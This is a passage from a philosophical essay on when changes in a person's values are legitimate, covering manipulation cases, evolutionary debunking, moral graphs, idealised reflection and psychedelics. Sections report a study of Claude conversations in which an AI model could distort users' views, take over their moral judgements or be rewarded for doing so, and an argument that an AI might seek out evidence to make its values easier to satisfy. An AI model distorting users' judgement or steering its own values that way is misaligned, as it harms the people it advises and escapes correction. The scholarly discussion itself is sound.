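The city firm turns her down. If she claims to prefer the local practice but still envies every friend with a prestigious job, her preference doesn't fit her weights, which is sour grapes. If she works at caring less about prestige until she gives it a weight of only 0.3, she has reason to prefer the local practice. We can check which happened by seeing how she judges other people's careers, or what she does if the city firm later offers her the job.

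Bovens's distinction is useful, but it concerns whether a person's preferences fit together, and thorough manipulation can make them fit perfectly. McKenna (2012), in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, discusses an example that the philosopher Robert Kane took from B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*. The planners of a community condition its members from childhood to want only what they can have, so the members are wholeheartedly content and nobody needs to be coerced or punished. They show no sign of sour grapes, because they never wanted anything they couldn't have. A woman who grows up in an oppressive society may similarly learn to value obedience so completely that her preferences all agree.

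What is wrong in these cases depends on who restricted the options and how. The lawyer couldn't have the city job, but she chose how to respond, whereas the planners in *Walden Two* chose both the residents' options and their response.

### Keeping the ability to change course

Under Ammann's criterion, a change of values is more legitimate the more the person herself determines the process and the more she can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel chose to listen to jazz and could have stopped at any point. Elsa may have gone to her first few meetings freely, but the cult then exploited her psychological weaknesses so that she could no longer steer what was happening to her.

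The ability to change course has to be an ability to influence how a value changes over time, not to drop it at will. McKenna points out that he couldn't stop caring about his wife's welfare right now if he tried, and he suspects that most people's values are like this. Education or therapy might change such a value over months or years.

Ammann tests the criterion on Finley, who has no opinion about jazz. A recommender system starts showing Finley videos about the joys of jazz, and within a few weeks Finley is obsessed, going to concerts and reading books about it. Ammann finds this case ambiguous. Unlike Daniel, Finley didn't start with an inkling that jazz was valuable, and was passively exposed to it. The company's commercial interests probably shaped the recommendations more than any wish to broaden Finley's tastes, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. But what happened to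 Finley is nowhere near as bad as what happened to Elsa.

The possibility of compulsion is more serious than the role of accident or commercial interests. Plenty of people discover music by accident, perhaps because a neighbour plays it, and nobody thinks worse of their taste for that. Record shops have commercial interests too. If Finley could easily skip the videos or take a week off, and the system would have moved on to gardening once Finley got bored, Finley had a good deal of control. But the system was following what kept Finley watching, which may differ from what Finley found worthwhile. Christman would add that it matters whether Finley would mind if they learned how the system had picked the videos.

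Finley may have come to love jazz without anyone at the company wanting it, and this matters on some accounts of manipulation. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* considers whether the problem with manipulation is that it subjects a person to another agent's will. If so, a stroke that happened to give Beth Ann's values would not raise this problem. Nobody would have wronged Beth, but she would still have had no say in losing the life she had chosen. That seems enough to make the change illegitimate in Ammann's sense.

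In *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, Sripada describes another disagreement about why manipulated people seem unfree. Philosophers who think that free will is impossible if earlier causes determine everything say that manipulated people lack ultimate control over their actions. Many of their opponents say that manipulation damages people's psychological capacities. The first explanation doesn't help much in judging changes of value, because if earlier causes do determine everything, Daniel lacks ultimate control as much as Elsa does.

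A person can also lose the ability to change course without any pressure or damage. In later work, Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which a simple measure of a value replaces the value itself. For example, a student who cares about learning begins to follow her grade average. She pays attention to whatever raises it and gradually stops noticing what doesn't, such as curiosity. She is still free to change course, but she no longer sees any reason to. Being able to correct a change therefore requires being able to notice that it has gone wrong.

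### First values and agents with no past

Small children can't consent to the values their parents give them, or do much to steer the process. If legitimacy required consent, nobody's first values would be legitimate, and presumably neither would the later values that grew out of them. Christman's observation that nobody is self-made rules out any criterion this strict.

One solution is to require only that certain things did not happen. Mele calls this a negative historical condition, as opposed to a positive one that requires the agent to have acted before. A child who picks up kindness from her parents meets the negative condition, because nobody has bypassed capacities that she doesn't yet have. But the condition is too weak, because a child whose parents drill her never to question them also meets it. Her parents prevent those capacities from developing rather than bypassing them. So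 we also need to ask whether an upbringing helps the child become able to assess and revise what it has taught her.

McKenna suggests that it doesn't matter how children acquire their first values, since that is a matter of luck either way. Mele replies with the case of Mickey, a nice little boy who is just becoming old enough to be responsible for what he does. Overnight, manipulators replace his values with those of a little rascal, and the next day he gleefully does something unkind. Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame him. Mickey wasn't responsible for his old values, but he had played a small part in forming them by learning from the consequences of his actions and changing his behaviour. The manipulators cut that process short. Legitimacy can therefore matter even for values that a child isn't yet responsible for.

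Another objection concerns agents with no history. Mele imagines Athena, who comes into existence by magic with a full set of beliefs, desires and values and the ability to shed any of them. He isn't sure that such a being is possible. If she is, he thinks she could be responsible for the first thing she does, which is why he prefers a negative condition. Athena is less of a problem for an account of legitimate change, because her first values didn't come about through a change and so are neither legitimate nor illegitimate in this sense.

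A harder case is Ernie, from Mele's work on manipulation and responsibility. Diana, a being who knows everything about the present state of the universe and its laws, creates a zygote so that the person it becomes, Ernie, will perform a certain action thirty years later. Ernie grows up in the usual way, and we can suppose that he thinks carefully about each change in his values and could stop any that he disliked. Each change then looks as legitimate as Daniel's, but Diana chose the starting point because she knew where it would lead. Mele is undecided about whether Ernie is responsible. Ernie's changes are legitimate if legitimacy depends on whether each step engaged his capacities, but they may not be if it depends on who determined the course of his life.

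### Choosing a process that cannot be stopped

By Ammann's criterion, a person who freely chooses an irreversible change does well on self-determination but badly on the ability to correct course. Christman would treat the choice as decisive. He argues that for any way of forming values, however strange, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants her values formed that way. If they are, the process expresses her self-government.

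This seems right about the walker who steps onto a hanging bridge knowing that stopping halfway would be dangerous, but less right about the believer who joins a closed community so that he will never doubt again. Both give up control in advance, but the walker gets it back on the other side and can then decide where to go. The believer gives it up for good so that his later self can't reconsider.

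The ability to stop or reverse a change matters because people often misjudge where it will lead. Someone who gives up that ability should therefore know more at the start. If she has talked to people who made the same change, including some who regret it, and has tried a milder version first, she has less need to be able to stop later. An irreversible change can therefore be legitimate, but it needs better preparation than Daniel's.

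### Handing moral judgement to an AI model

Researchers at Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto looked for distorted judgement in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. *Who's in Charge?*, their January 2026 paper, gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI model could mislead her about whether the forest contains endangered species, which would distort her view of reality. It could also pressure her, without her noticing, into thinking that economic needs should come first. Her facts would then be correct, but her value judgement wouldn't be authentic. Or it could draft a public comment for her that misstates her position, so that her action doesn't match her values.

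A conversation rarely reveals what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. For value judgements, they rated how far the user left the judging to the model. At the lowest level, the model helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives. At the highest, she systematically leaves moral judgement to the model and may say that she trusts only its ethical guidance. The test is historical because the rating depends on how the user reached her verdict, so two users could reach the same verdict about a quarrel with a friend and receive different ratings.

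| Type of distortion | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| View of reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | between 0.01% and 0.076% | none found |
| Action | between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but the researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

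When users left value judgements to the model, it most often judged someone's character, for example by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely argued with them. This makes the conversations hard to classify by Ammann's criterion, since the users started the process and could have stopped it. The researchers consider deference disempowering only if it leads a person to false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or actions that don't match their values.

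The researchers found no confirmed cases for value judgements, but this is weak evidence that there were none. They could detect a case only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation, for instance by expressing regret. A user who adopted the model's standards and was happy with them would have nothing to report, just as Beth has no complaints about her new life. Most users who came to hold distorted views of reality went on believing what the model had confirmed.

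Users' ratings have the same weakness. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion were rated positively more often than average. Conversations with signs that a value judgement or an action had actually been distorted were rated positively less often than average, which is unsurprising because those signs often included regret. A company that trained a model on such ratings might therefore reward it for making people's judgements for them. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, selecting the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were.

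Between late 2024 and late 2025, potential distortion became more common in the rated conversations, rising sharply around June 2025. The researchers can't say why. The model changed during that time, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

All the conversations were with one company's model, and some of the researchers work for that company. Claude models also classified the conversations. More than 95 per cent of their ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so a model could rate a severe case as moderate and still count as agreeing.

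The study also measured value judgements, not changes in values. The researchers compared a person's judgements with the values she already had, which they describe as deep principles that each person must discover for herself. If months of conversation with a model changed those principles, her later judgements would fit her new values and might look authentic. To tell whether that change was legitimate, the researchers would have to follow the same person over those months, but they could see only one conversation at a time.

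## Whether a new value can be better than the old one

The researchers who studied Claude's conversations think that people have to discover their own deepest principles, which implies that people can be wrong about them. A belief is wrong if it doesn't match the facts, but it is less obvious what a wrong value would fail to match. When the testimony of escaped slaves moves a slave owner to free his own slaves, most people would say that his new values are better than his old ones and that he came to them in an acceptable way. To call the new values better, they need some standard for comparing them with the old ones.

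### What could make a value mistaken

Realists about value think there are facts about what is good or right that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. On this view, slavery was wrong even where everyone approved of it, and the slave owner's new values are better because they are closer to the truth. If realists are right, we could in principle judge a way of changing values by its reliability, as we do with beliefs.

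Other philosophers judge a new value by the person's own deeper commitments. Perhaps the slave owner always thought that nobody should suffer for someone else's convenience, but refused to apply this to his slaves. If so, his new values correct the old ones by a standard he already held. But by this test, a man whose deepest commitments were cruel could improve only by becoming more consistently cruel.

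A sceptic thinks the new values can be better only by the standard of somebody's values. She can criticise the slave owner's factual mistakes, such as thinking that his slaves didn't mind being sold. She can also condemn slavery by her own values, but she admits that he could have condemned her by his. And she can still object to what the cult did to Elsa, even if she thinks loving jazz is no better than being bored by it.

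### Evolution and the truth about value

Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that realism about value fits badly with what we know about evolution. Nearly everyone thinks they have more reason to help their own children than to help strangers, and ancestors who thought so left more descendants. Had our species evolved differently, we would probably value different things. Darwin speculated that if people were raised under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

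The realist has to explain how these evolutionary influences relate to the independent facts about value. If there is no relation, our values could match those facts only by luck. The realist could instead say that knowing the truth about value helped our ancestors to survive. Street replies with a simpler explanation. People who valued their children looked after them, and this would have increased the number of their descendants whether or not parents really ought to look after their children. Beliefs about predators are different, because an ancestor who thought a lion was nearby gained from running away only if there was one.

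Street concludes that truths about value depend on our attitudes. If so, we don't need luck to explain why our values are roughly right, because different things would have been worth pursuing for creatures with different attitudes.

Realists have several replies. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the claim that our moral attitudes track moral facts against the three main objections to it. *Darwin and moral realism* argues that evolution raises no new problem for realists, and illustrates this with the claim that pain is usually bad. If the claim is true, evolution led us towards a truth by making us dislike the pain of injury. If it is false, our values probably are badly mistaken, and a realist can accept that.

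This reply shows that realism is consistent with evolution, but it doesn't show which of the two cases we are in. Someone who says that pain is obviously bad, and that evolution therefore guided her well, is assuming the value she needs to check, much as Alicia would be assuming her reasoning was sound if she checked it by repeating it. But unlike Alicia, she can't set aside everything in doubt, because evolution influenced all her values.

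Another common reply, explained in *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma*, a 2011 Harvard course handout, is that the argument proves too much. Evolution also shaped our sense of what counts as a good reason to believe something. If that made reasons for action depend on our attitudes, it would seem to make reasons for belief depend on them too. Many people find it much harder to accept that what we should believe about the weather depends on our attitudes.

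### Debunking one value at a time

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain arguments like Street's with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that this belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but the person no longer has any justification for it. Similarly, learning that evolution produced a value shows that having the value is no evidence that it is right, though it doesn't show that the value is mistaken.

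The argument is more useful against particular values, because it then leaves other values to judge them by. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use it against egoism but think concern for everyone's good survives it. François Jaquet argues that people rank humans above other animals because of tribal tendencies that have nothing to do with the truth. Someone who accepted this argument might start caring more about animals, and she would have changed for a reason rather than because of pressure or a drug.

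But she would have to decide how far to take it. Dale and Saad point out that tribal tendencies may also lie behind our special concern for friends and family. If she discarded every value with that origin, she might discard good ones, so she can't tell from a value's origin alone whether to keep it.

Making values depend on attitudes doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose what is right for a person is whatever she would accept after fully informed reflection, and she thinks wasting food is always wrong. If she would drop this view after learning how it evolved, its evolutionary origin counts against it by the standard her own attitudes set.

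Dale and Saad are mainly concerned with AI systems that might change their values after encountering such arguments. Keeping the arguments from a system is risky, because it may find them later on the internet, or work out that its developers hid them and infer that they are sound. A system open to these arguments might seek out the ones that would give it values that are easier to satisfy, which would be arranging its evidence like the café owner who saw only good reviews.

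They recommend erring towards too little change. A powerful system that wrongly abandons good values could cause a catastrophe, whereas people can usually correct a system that has wrongly kept its old ones. They propose a parliament of AI systems with very different outlooks, which acts only when most or all of its members agree. To test it, developers could invent evidence that the belief that early death is bad comes purely from evolution. They would then ask the members to vote on killing a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without telling them that the person doesn't exist. If the rules required unanimity, one dissenting member could prevent the killing.

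Such a parliament protects whatever values its members share, including bad ones. A parliament of slave owners would have been very slow to abolish slavery, even if its members disagreed about everything else.

### Removing an error without a neutral standard

The philosopher Charles Taylor thinks we can show that one moral view is better than another without first proving what is valuable. In "Explanation and Practical Reason", he distinguishes two ways of arguing about morality. One is to derive conclusions from premises that any rational person must accept, which leads to scepticism when people can't find such premises. The other is to start from what an opponent already cares about, and show him that confusion, or something he is unwilling to face, has kept him from seeing what follows. Taylor thinks the second way is often available even against people who do terrible things, because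 they rarely claim that there is nothing wrong with killing. Instead they argue that their case is an exception, and others can challenge that argument.

Taylor argues that a new view is better than the old one if moving to it removes a contradiction, clears up a confusion or takes account of something the old view ignored, even if we have no way to measure either view by itself. We would normally expect to measure both views against some standard first, and then conclude that moving from the worse to the better is progress. In one of his examples, Joe isn't sure whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and vaguely assumes that nobody can love and resent the same person. When he realises that people can do both, he recognises that he loves her. He is confident that he understands himself better now because he can see what was confusing him before.

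The slave owner may have made a similar mistake. Suppose he thinks it is terrible to separate a mother from her child, but sells the children of slaves because he tells himself that their mothers soon forget. The testimony shows that this excuse is false. Somebody who had read it could come to accept such sales only by forgetting the testimony, ignoring it or finding another excuse. Elsa can't explain her conversion as the correction of a mistake, because her earlier indifference to jazz involved none that the cult's drugs could have corrected.

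Converts of every kind say they used to be confused, which makes it hard to tell whether a new value is better. A cult recruit may say that selfishness blinded him and that his teachers cured him of it. To judge whether he has lost an error or gained one, we need a view of what counts as an error, and his own view will have come from his teachers. *Charles Taylor on overcoming incommensurability* (2000) argues that all the evidence from such transitions is compatible with a thorough relativism. It adds that even if Taylor's arguments succeeded, someone could keep rejecting the new view without being irrational.

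That criticism is strongest in the case of a slave owner who never cared about mothers and children, because the testimony can't appeal to anything he already values. It is weaker if he did care, because his critics can describe his excuse, show that it was false and point out that his concern for families didn't depend on it. A recruit's teachers may not be able to do the same for the errors they claim to have removed.

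### Asking people which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, turned Taylor's idea into a survey. They wanted a record of people's values that developers could use to train a chatbot. They didn't want simply to average those values, because that would discard what only some people had learned.

They recruited 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three messages that a user might send to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, and in the third, someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then interviewed participants about what an AI system should consider when it replied. If they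 answered with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had focused on. It summarised their answers on a "values card", a short list of things to focus on when making such a choice. About 97 per cent of participants completed a card, including some who began with slogans like "Abortion is murder".

GPT-4 also wrote short stories in which a fictional person stops choosing by the value on one card and starts choosing by the value on another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count a new value as wiser if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one in that situation. The new value might clarify what was important about the old one, or balance the old one with other concerns. If most participants agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew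 an arrow from the old value to the new one. For example, participants thought it wiser to help users express their own understanding than to give them a list of diverse viewpoints.

The result, which the researchers call a moral graph, contained 85 values and 100 arrows. It had only one small cycle, a set of values in which following the arrows leads back to the start. To find the wisest values, they used PageRank, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages. It passes support along the arrows, so if one participant says that A is wiser than B, and another says that D is wiser than A, the first participant's judgement also counts in favour of D. The researchers hoped the ranking would reflect expertise without anyone having to choose the experts.

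The researchers found one sign that it did. Women who had considered an abortion expressed one value most often, which the researchers called "Informed Autonomy". It rose to the top of the ranking for that question as the researchers added more participants' judgements, but fell slightly when they counted direct votes instead. This is only one value on one question, and it came up in only about 13 of 60 conversations (22 per cent).

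About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process. When the researchers showed people where their own value had ended up, next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, 89 per cent thought the position was fair. About 70 per cent said they had learned something about other people's values.

This is good evidence that people with different politics can agree about some changes in values, but weaker evidence that those changes are improvements. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants. Researchers could test for this by giving other participants equally persuasive stories about the same changes in reverse. Participants were also judging how a chatbot should advise a girl who is considering an abortion, which is easier to agree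 on than whether abortion is wrong. And a society of slave owners might have drawn a graph with many arrows pointing from better values to worse ones.

The researchers planned to train a model on a larger graph. Edelman has since extended his argument from chatbots to institutions under the name "full-stack AI alignment". In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, he argues that voting, markets and social media recommenders rely on very primitive information about what people care about, and that language models could let people express what matters to them much more fully. Institutions would then have a better record of people's values, but would still need a way to tell which values were wiser.

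### What a better-informed self would want

Another approach is to ask what people would value if they could think under much better conditions. Idealised reflection is the reasoning an agent would do with more knowledge, time and skill, and many philosophers have used it as a standard for the values the agent actually has. Write I for some way of improving a person's thinking, a for the person as she is, and V for the values someone holds. Then her correct values are

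$$V(I(a))$$

If her present values differ from these, she is mistaken, even if there are no facts about value independent of her.

Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. A man who wants a career only because he wrongly thinks it would impress his father would lose that desire once he had fully taken in the truth. In 1986 Peter Railton proposed asking what a fully informed version of someone would want her actual self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. Railton's wording matters because what a fully informed person wants for herself may not suit someone who knows less. For example,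 she would have no use for a library but might want her uninformed self to visit one.

Yudkowsky applied the idea to all of humanity in 2004, in a proposal called coherent extrapolated volition. A powerful AI system would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act on those wishes where they agreed. Klingefjord and colleagues, who quote this passage, object that nobody could inspect the system's reasoning, so nobody could tell whether it had gone wrong. They prefer a written record of values that people can check.

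David Sobel raised an influential objection to standards of this kind in 1994. He argued that full information includes knowing what different lives are like from the inside, and that no single person could know this about all the lives open to her. One of those lives might be that of an Amish woman who knows little about the outside world. An adviser who had already lived several other lives couldn't experience this life as the woman does, because the adviser would remember the alternatives. If the adviser forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all her memories at the end, she would have verdicts reached from different points of view, and it isn't clear how she should combine them. Sobel also suggested that an adviser with such superior abilities might consider an ordinary life barely worth living, much as some people feel about living with severe brain damage.

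Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that anyone who could absorb so much information would need a very different personality from the person she was advising, so it is unclear why that person should accept her advice. Aneri might reasonably ask the same about the police officer she would become, though the officer is far more like her than a being who knows everything. A defender could reply that people often take advice from those unlike them, such as doctors. But a doctor mostly advises patients on how to get what they already want, whereas the ideal adviser is supposed to determine what is worth wanting.

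### When the order of learning matters

Even if we agreed about what an ideal adviser should know, her values might depend on the order in which she learned it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman gives adventure a weight of 0.5 and tranquillity the rest. Each moving memoir she reads shifts the weight she gives adventure halfway towards the author's, which is 1 for an explorer and 0 for a monk. If she reads the explorer's memoir first and then the monk's, she ends up giving adventure a weight of 0.375, but if she reads them in the opposite order, she ends up at 0.625.

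| Order | After one memoir | After both |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer, then monk | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Monk, then explorer | 0.25 | 0.625 |

She has read the same two books in both cases, but she ends up favouring tranquillity in one and adventure in the other. If she were conditionalizing on evidence, the order wouldn't matter. The commuter who hears a forecast and sees a cloud ends up with the same credence in rain whichever comes first.

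People's early experiences influence which books they read, which friends they make and which arguments they take seriously. Reading more may therefore not make the order matter less, and the woman could end up with different values depending on what she read first. Further reflection could widen that difference as easily as narrow it.

### Choosing how to reflect

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that these problems undermine the hope that idealised reflection can provide an authoritative standard. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being's ideal world is full of tiny mirror-like machines and intricate patterns of light, which the being says are a bit like happiness but probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create either that world or one full of happy puppies, and the being tells him that choosing the puppies would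 be a terrible mistake. The being may have seen something precious that Carlsmith can't understand, or its values may have gone badly wrong as it became more intelligent.

Suppose an altruist learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, would turn her into an egoist. If her ideal self has read everything, that includes the novel. She might now regard the book as brainwashing, but after reading it she would regard it as a source of insight. Before we can say what her idealised values are, we have to decide whether reading it is a legitimate way for her to change.

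Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure. One is to pick it without consulting the person's attitudes, for example by requiring full information. But if facts alone can't determine what she should value, more facts won't either. They also won't determine how she should weigh her intuitions about particular cases against simple general principles.

Another option is to let the agent's current attitudes decide how she should reflect. But she may be as divided about that as about everything else. This option would also make her views about reflection immune from criticism. For example, if a man wanted his ideal self to stop thinking as soon as it had confirmed his prejudices, that would by definition be the right way for him to reflect.

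The remaining option is to use whatever procedure she would choose after reflecting. This is circular, like choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. A procedure can also too easily lead people to approve of it. Brainwashing could convince someone that brainwashing is the ideal way to discover one's values, just as the man who expects the weather to reverse approves of his own method.

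Reflection can still be useful despite these objections. Carlsmith allows that nearly all the selves a person might plausibly become could agree on some points. For example, perhaps none of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake. Where they disagree, he thinks the person can consult them as advisers but has to choose for herself which to follow, and that this choice partly creates her values instead of discovering them. He thinks this makes the view closer to existentialism than to realism.

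If he is right, people may have good reason to be wary of each other's ideal selves too. Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* describes a tendency in thinking about AI risk to trust fewer and fewer agents, humans included, to reshape the universe according to the values they would reach on reflection. Coherent extrapolated volition avoids some of this distrust by acting only where people's idealised wishes agree, but how often those wishes agree depends on how the system idealises them.

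### Whether standards of legitimacy can correct themselves

In *Legitimate Deliberation*, Demski presents legitimate reasoning as a better account of what coherent extrapolated volition was meant to achieve. He suspects that legitimacy is as complex as human values, and his list of the marks of good reasoning shows why. Some items concern the argument itself. For example, it should make few assumptions, and there should be no equally good argument for the opposite conclusion. Others concern the reasoner, who should be trying to find the truth, not to reach a conclusion chosen in advance. Others are social, such as whether the people affected had a chance to object and whether the argument fits with how similar cases have been decided.

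Many of these marks apply to changes in values as well as beliefs. They count in favour of the slave owner's change because people of many backgrounds find the case against slavery convincing when they hear it, and because the slaves, whom slavery affected most, had never had a chance to object to it. The marks count against the change the novel caused in the altruist if an equally moving book would have changed her back. But no single mark settles a case. The first abolitionists, for example, were right to change their minds even though few people found their arguments convincing.

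Demski's hope that a roughly legitimate AI system would correct itself relies on legitimacy being like a basin, where a ball rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside. A simple model, which is not Demski's, shows what this would take. Let e be the share of a reasoner's standards that are wrong. Suppose each review removes half of the errors, but using faulty standards to do the reviewing introduces new ones:

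$$e_{\text{next}} = \tfrac{1}{2}e + e^2$$

A reasoner keeps improving if e starts below 0.5 and keeps getting worse if it starts above. For example, e falls from 0.4 to 0.36, then to about 0.31 and 0.25, but it rises from 0.6 to 0.66, then to about 0.77 and 0.97. The recruit whose cult taught him that doubt is a sin may start above 0.5, because the harder he examines his standards, the more firmly he rejects whatever could correct them.

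The model counts all errors equally, but Demski recognises that some are much more dangerous than others. A system that ruled out most ways of manipulating people but missed one could use the one it missed to corrupt all its later feedback. He therefore thinks his argument needs a measure of how close a reasoner is to legitimacy, defined so that nothing will go catastrophically wrong if the reasoner is close. He doesn't yet have such a measure.

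A reader of the essay raised the deeper objection that people's ideas of legitimacy are themselves preferences about how to settle conflicts, and that these preferences conflict too, both between people and within one person. Suppose one community thinks a moral change is legitimate only if its elders approve, and another thinks it must survive open criticism. Each could correct its mistakes by its own standard for centuries, and the two might end up further apart than they began. There would then be several basins, and where a reasoner ended up would depend on where it started. This is the problem of the two memoirs again, except that the communities also disagree about how to judge the order of reading.

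Demski intends legitimacy to be a single ideal for everyone. If there is such an ideal, one of the communities may be in the wrong basin, but it couldn't find this out by its own methods. The reader advised using people's existing notions of legitimacy to resolve the conflicts among them, one locally acceptable step at a time, while admitting that slightly different notions would have led to a different outcome.

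How much this disagreement matters depends on the case. Both communities would object if outsiders secretly drugged their children to change the children's values, and both could learn to recognise subtler forms of manipulation. They would probably never agree about the believer who joins a closed community so that he will never doubt again. The elders would say he is protecting what he values most, while their critics would say he is giving up his only chance of finding out that he was wrong.

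## Drugs and brain stimulation that change beliefs and values

Hardly anyone would defend outsiders who secretly drugged a community's children to change their values, but much of what makes this wrong is that it is done in secret and to children. Adults often alter their own brain chemistry. A juror who drinks coffee, catches up on sleep or starts taking an antidepressant may reach a different verdict as a result, and few people would object to it for that reason.

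A chemical cause can't disqualify a change by itself, because every change of mind involves the brain's chemistry. The testimony of escaped slaves altered the slave owner's brain too. For beliefs, it matters more whether a drug makes someone better at responding to evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tired juror believes 60 per cent of honest witnesses and 40 per cent of liars, and that coffee changes these figures to 85 and 15 per cent. If half the witnesses are honest, coffee raises the proportion of honest witnesses among those she believes from 60 to 85 per cent. A drug that made her trusting might lead her to believe 95 per cent of both groups, and then only half of those she believed would be honest.

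Treatment for depression is harder to judge, because it also changes what seems worth doing. If a woman loved gardening before she became ill, an antidepressant that revives her interest restores a value she had. Someone who has been depressed since childhood has no earlier values to restore, so we need another reason to call the change acceptable.

### Metaphysical beliefs after psychedelics

Psychedelic drugs such as psilocybin, found in magic mushrooms, may do the opposite of van Fraassen's dietary deficiency and weaken people's belief in materialism. In *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021) surveyed people a week before they took a psychedelic at a ceremony or retreat, and again four weeks and six months afterwards. Participants rated statements about reality, such as that the mind is only a set of physical properties of the brain, or that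 mind is a fundamental quality of all things (panpsychism).

Four weeks later, the average score had moved away from materialism by 0.33 standard deviations, and after six months by 0.46. The standard deviation here measures the spread in how much individuals changed. If the changes followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.33 would mean that about 63 per cent of people moved away from materialism and the rest moved towards it. The shifts were larger among people taking a psychedelic for the first time, at 0.53 and 0.73. Participants also became more inclined to believe in fate, but for the group as a whole this change had faded by six months.

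The survey had no comparison group. In total, 866 people answered the questions about their beliefs, but the comparisons over time include only 122 of them. People whose ceremony had changed their outlook may have been more willing to keep answering. Timmermann's group therefore put similar questions to patients in a randomised trial for depression. Thirty received two 25 mg doses of psilocybin, and 29 received the antidepressant escitalopram with two 1 mg doses of psilocybin, too little to have much effect. Six weeks later, the psilocybin group had moved away from materialism by 0.45 standard deviations, while the escitalopram group showed no significant change. But the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.041) only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. On the more usual two-tailed test, the p-value would be about 0.08.

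Patients can also usually tell whether they have taken a strong psychedelic, so their expectations may affect what they report. According to *Predictors of the Effectiveness of Psychedelics in Treating Depression*, patients in this trial expected about 54 per cent improvement from psilocybin and 28 per cent from escitalopram. Their expectations of psilocybin did not predict how much their depression improved, but their general suggestibility did. These findings concern mood rather than metaphysical beliefs, but in the ceremonies, beliefs shifted more in people who had felt emotionally in tune with the group, and the strength of this link depended on how readily they conformed to their peers.

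A larger survey mostly did not find this shift. For *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status*, Nayak, White and colleagues (2024) questioned 657 people who planned to take psilocybin outside a laboratory, then questioned them again afterwards. Participants became more inclined to attribute minds to things such as plants and rocks, but their metaphysical beliefs hardly changed, and neither did whether they considered themselves believers, agnostics or atheists. In an earlier survey, *A Single Belief-Changing Psychedelic Experience Is Associated With Increased Attribution of Consciousness*, participants reported on an experience they already described as belief-changing and rated their earlier beliefs from memory. That design selects people who think they changed and relies on them to recall their earlier beliefs accurately.

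Some people's metaphysical beliefs probably change after they take a psychedelic, but the average effect is uncertain, as is how much of it comes from the drug rather than the people around them. Timmermann's group suggests measuring the beliefs of the people who organise ceremonies and run trials. If participants' beliefs moved towards those of the organisers, suggestion would be the likely explanation. If participants moved towards panpsychism even when the organisers were materialists, suggestion would be less likely, but the drug might still produce the belief whether or not it is true, as the imaginary flying drug did.

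### How a psychedelic might loosen beliefs

One theory of how psychedelics change beliefs is REBUS ("relaxed beliefs under psychedelics"). It assumes that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and corrects its predictions when they fail. *Pivotal mental states* explains that, in this theory, psychedelics reduce the weight the brain gives to its most general assumptions, so new information influences them more.

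A standard formula for combining two estimates shows how this would work. Write m_p for what a person already assumes and m_e for what the new information suggests, with weights w_p and w_e. Her revised estimate is

$$m_{\text{new}} = \frac{w_p\,m_p + w_e\,m_e}{w_p + w_e}$$

Suppose a depressed woman assumes that 10 per cent of her acquaintances like her, while her memories of how they treat her suggest 70 per cent. If her assumption has nine times the weight of the memories, her estimate rises only to 16 per cent. If the drug makes the weights equal, her estimate rises to 40 per cent. But the formula doesn't depend on the source of the new information, so her estimate would also rise to 40 per cent if the 70 per cent came from the flattery of a guide who had met her that morning.

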